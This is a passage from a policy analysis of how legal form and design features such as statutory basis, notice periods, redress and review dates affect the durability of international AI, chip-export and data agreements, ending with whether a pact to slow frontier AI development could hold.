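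Congress has also made non-binding agreements less secret. Since 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress any that could significantly affect foreign policy, and later publish them. This requirement does not apply to agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so Congress might see a Commerce Department memorandum on testing models but not a similar one signed by the National Security Agency. *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, found that the State Department relied only on the president's constitutional powers for every non-binding agreement published up to October 2025.

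### Which features would have helped?

Negotiators can choose more than the legal form. The table compares seven features with failures that have already happened.

| Feature | What it might have prevented | What it would not have stopped | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Five countries losing licence-free access to chips on three days' notice in November 2026 | Congress changing the law, as it did with India's nuclear fuel | Often years, unless a suitable law already exists |
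| Independent redress | One of the two main objections to Privacy Shield | The other objection, that the surveillance went too far | More than two years for the Data Privacy Framework's review court |
| Prior court opinion | The faulty legal basis of the 2004 passenger agreement | Later changes in the other country's law | About two and a half years in the Canadian case |
| Notice before withdrawal | The sudden loss of early access for British testers in September 2026 | A president who ignores the notice period | Little at the start, but a slower response in an emergency |
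| Fallback routes | Nothing, though they limit the damage | The original failure | Mostly money rather than time |
| Severable parts | The US-UK technology memorandum stalling over food standards and a tax | A fault in the central part of the agreement | Some extra negotiation |
| Review dates | Perhaps Safe Harbor's last two years with known faults | Privacy Shield's failure, despite annual reviews | Little, but investors may worry about each review |

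A statute would help most against a sudden change of policy. If Congress guaranteed chip licences to allies that met published conditions, the Commerce Department could not withdraw them with a new rule. If the department refused a licence, the buyer's American supplier could point to a clear command in the law. Claims against export controls have failed when the claimant could not name such a command. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to guarantee the independence of an agency that supervises an agreement.

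AI agreements need a different kind of redress from data agreements. The people who complained about Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield wanted to protect their own data, whereas a company that loses access to a model or chips wants someone to check the government's reasons. An independent panel could review those reasons within weeks, including any secret evidence. The review could take place after the order takes effect, so it need not cause delay. In June 2026, such a panel might have asked the Commerce Department why the order had to cover British hospitals and testers.

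A notice period is useful only if it is binding, but governments will want an exception for emergencies. Without an exception, the United States might have to leave a dangerous model available to foreign users for months, while a broad exception would let it call almost anything an emergency. A reasonable compromise would let a government suspend access immediately but require it to give its partners reasons within a few days and restore access after a fixed time unless it could justify a longer suspension.

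Negotiators can limit the damage from a privacy ruling by keeping personal data in a separate agreement. If a deal on compute included rules for sharing customers' identities, the EU court could block the entire deal because of those rules, as it did with the Canadian agreement over particular provisions. With two agreements, chip shipments could continue while negotiators fixed the rules on identities. The drawback is that a government may have accepted one part only in exchange for the other.

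Review dates need consequences, but milder ones than immediate expiry. Officials reviewed Privacy Shield every year and kept it going until the court struck it down. Section 702, by contrast, lapsed because Congress could not agree on a renewal in time. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada avoids both problems. At a joint review, the three governments can extend its term or let it expire (Zirpoli, 2025, *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements*). If one of them refuses an extension, they meet again every year, and the agreement runs until 2036 unless they agree to extend it.

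### Could an agreement to slow AI development last?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an American law that would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

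Governments could use a non-binding memorandum to start work on tools for checking what a data centre is doing. Each country would benefit from better tools, and either side could stop sharing if the other did. An official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division told Bradley and colleagues that his division uses non-binding agreements as "trust-building exercises" with countries such as China and Russia.

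Getting AI developers to slow down would require a much stronger agreement than a memorandum. A developer that waits 90 days loses time immediately and benefits only if its foreign rivals wait too.

A treaty would not be enough either, unless American law required companies to obey it. Export controls give the government little power over a model that Americans train and use at home, so Congress would have to pass something like Amodei's proposal first. Companies could then challenge that law in court, perhaps as a restriction on speech. In case they won, the agreement could let a foreign government suspend its own limits for as long as the American ones were not in force.

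The notice period for leaving the agreement would have to be longer than any waiting period it imposed on developers. If developers had to wait 90 days but their government could leave in 30, the government could free them from most of the delay by withdrawing. Requiring a year's notice, as the UN climate convention does, would prevent this. But a government that suspected a rival of cheating would probably not wait a year to respond, so the agreement would also need a quick way to investigate and a right to suspend the limits if inspectors confirmed a violation.

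If the EU joined, its court could review the agreement in advance, but that could take two and a half years, which is a long time in AI development. Applying the agreement provisionally would be faster but risky without Parliament's support. The Council's bank data agreement lacked that support and lasted ten days.

Inspectors would still know a lot about each country's models and data centres after an AI agreement ended. US nuclear cooperation agreements address a similar problem by requiring a country to keep safeguards on the material it has received, even if the agreement ends. They also let the United States demand the material back in some circumstances. An AI agreement could also impose a lasting duty to protect what inspectors had learned. A right of return would be much less useful for model weights, because a country could send them back and keep a copy.
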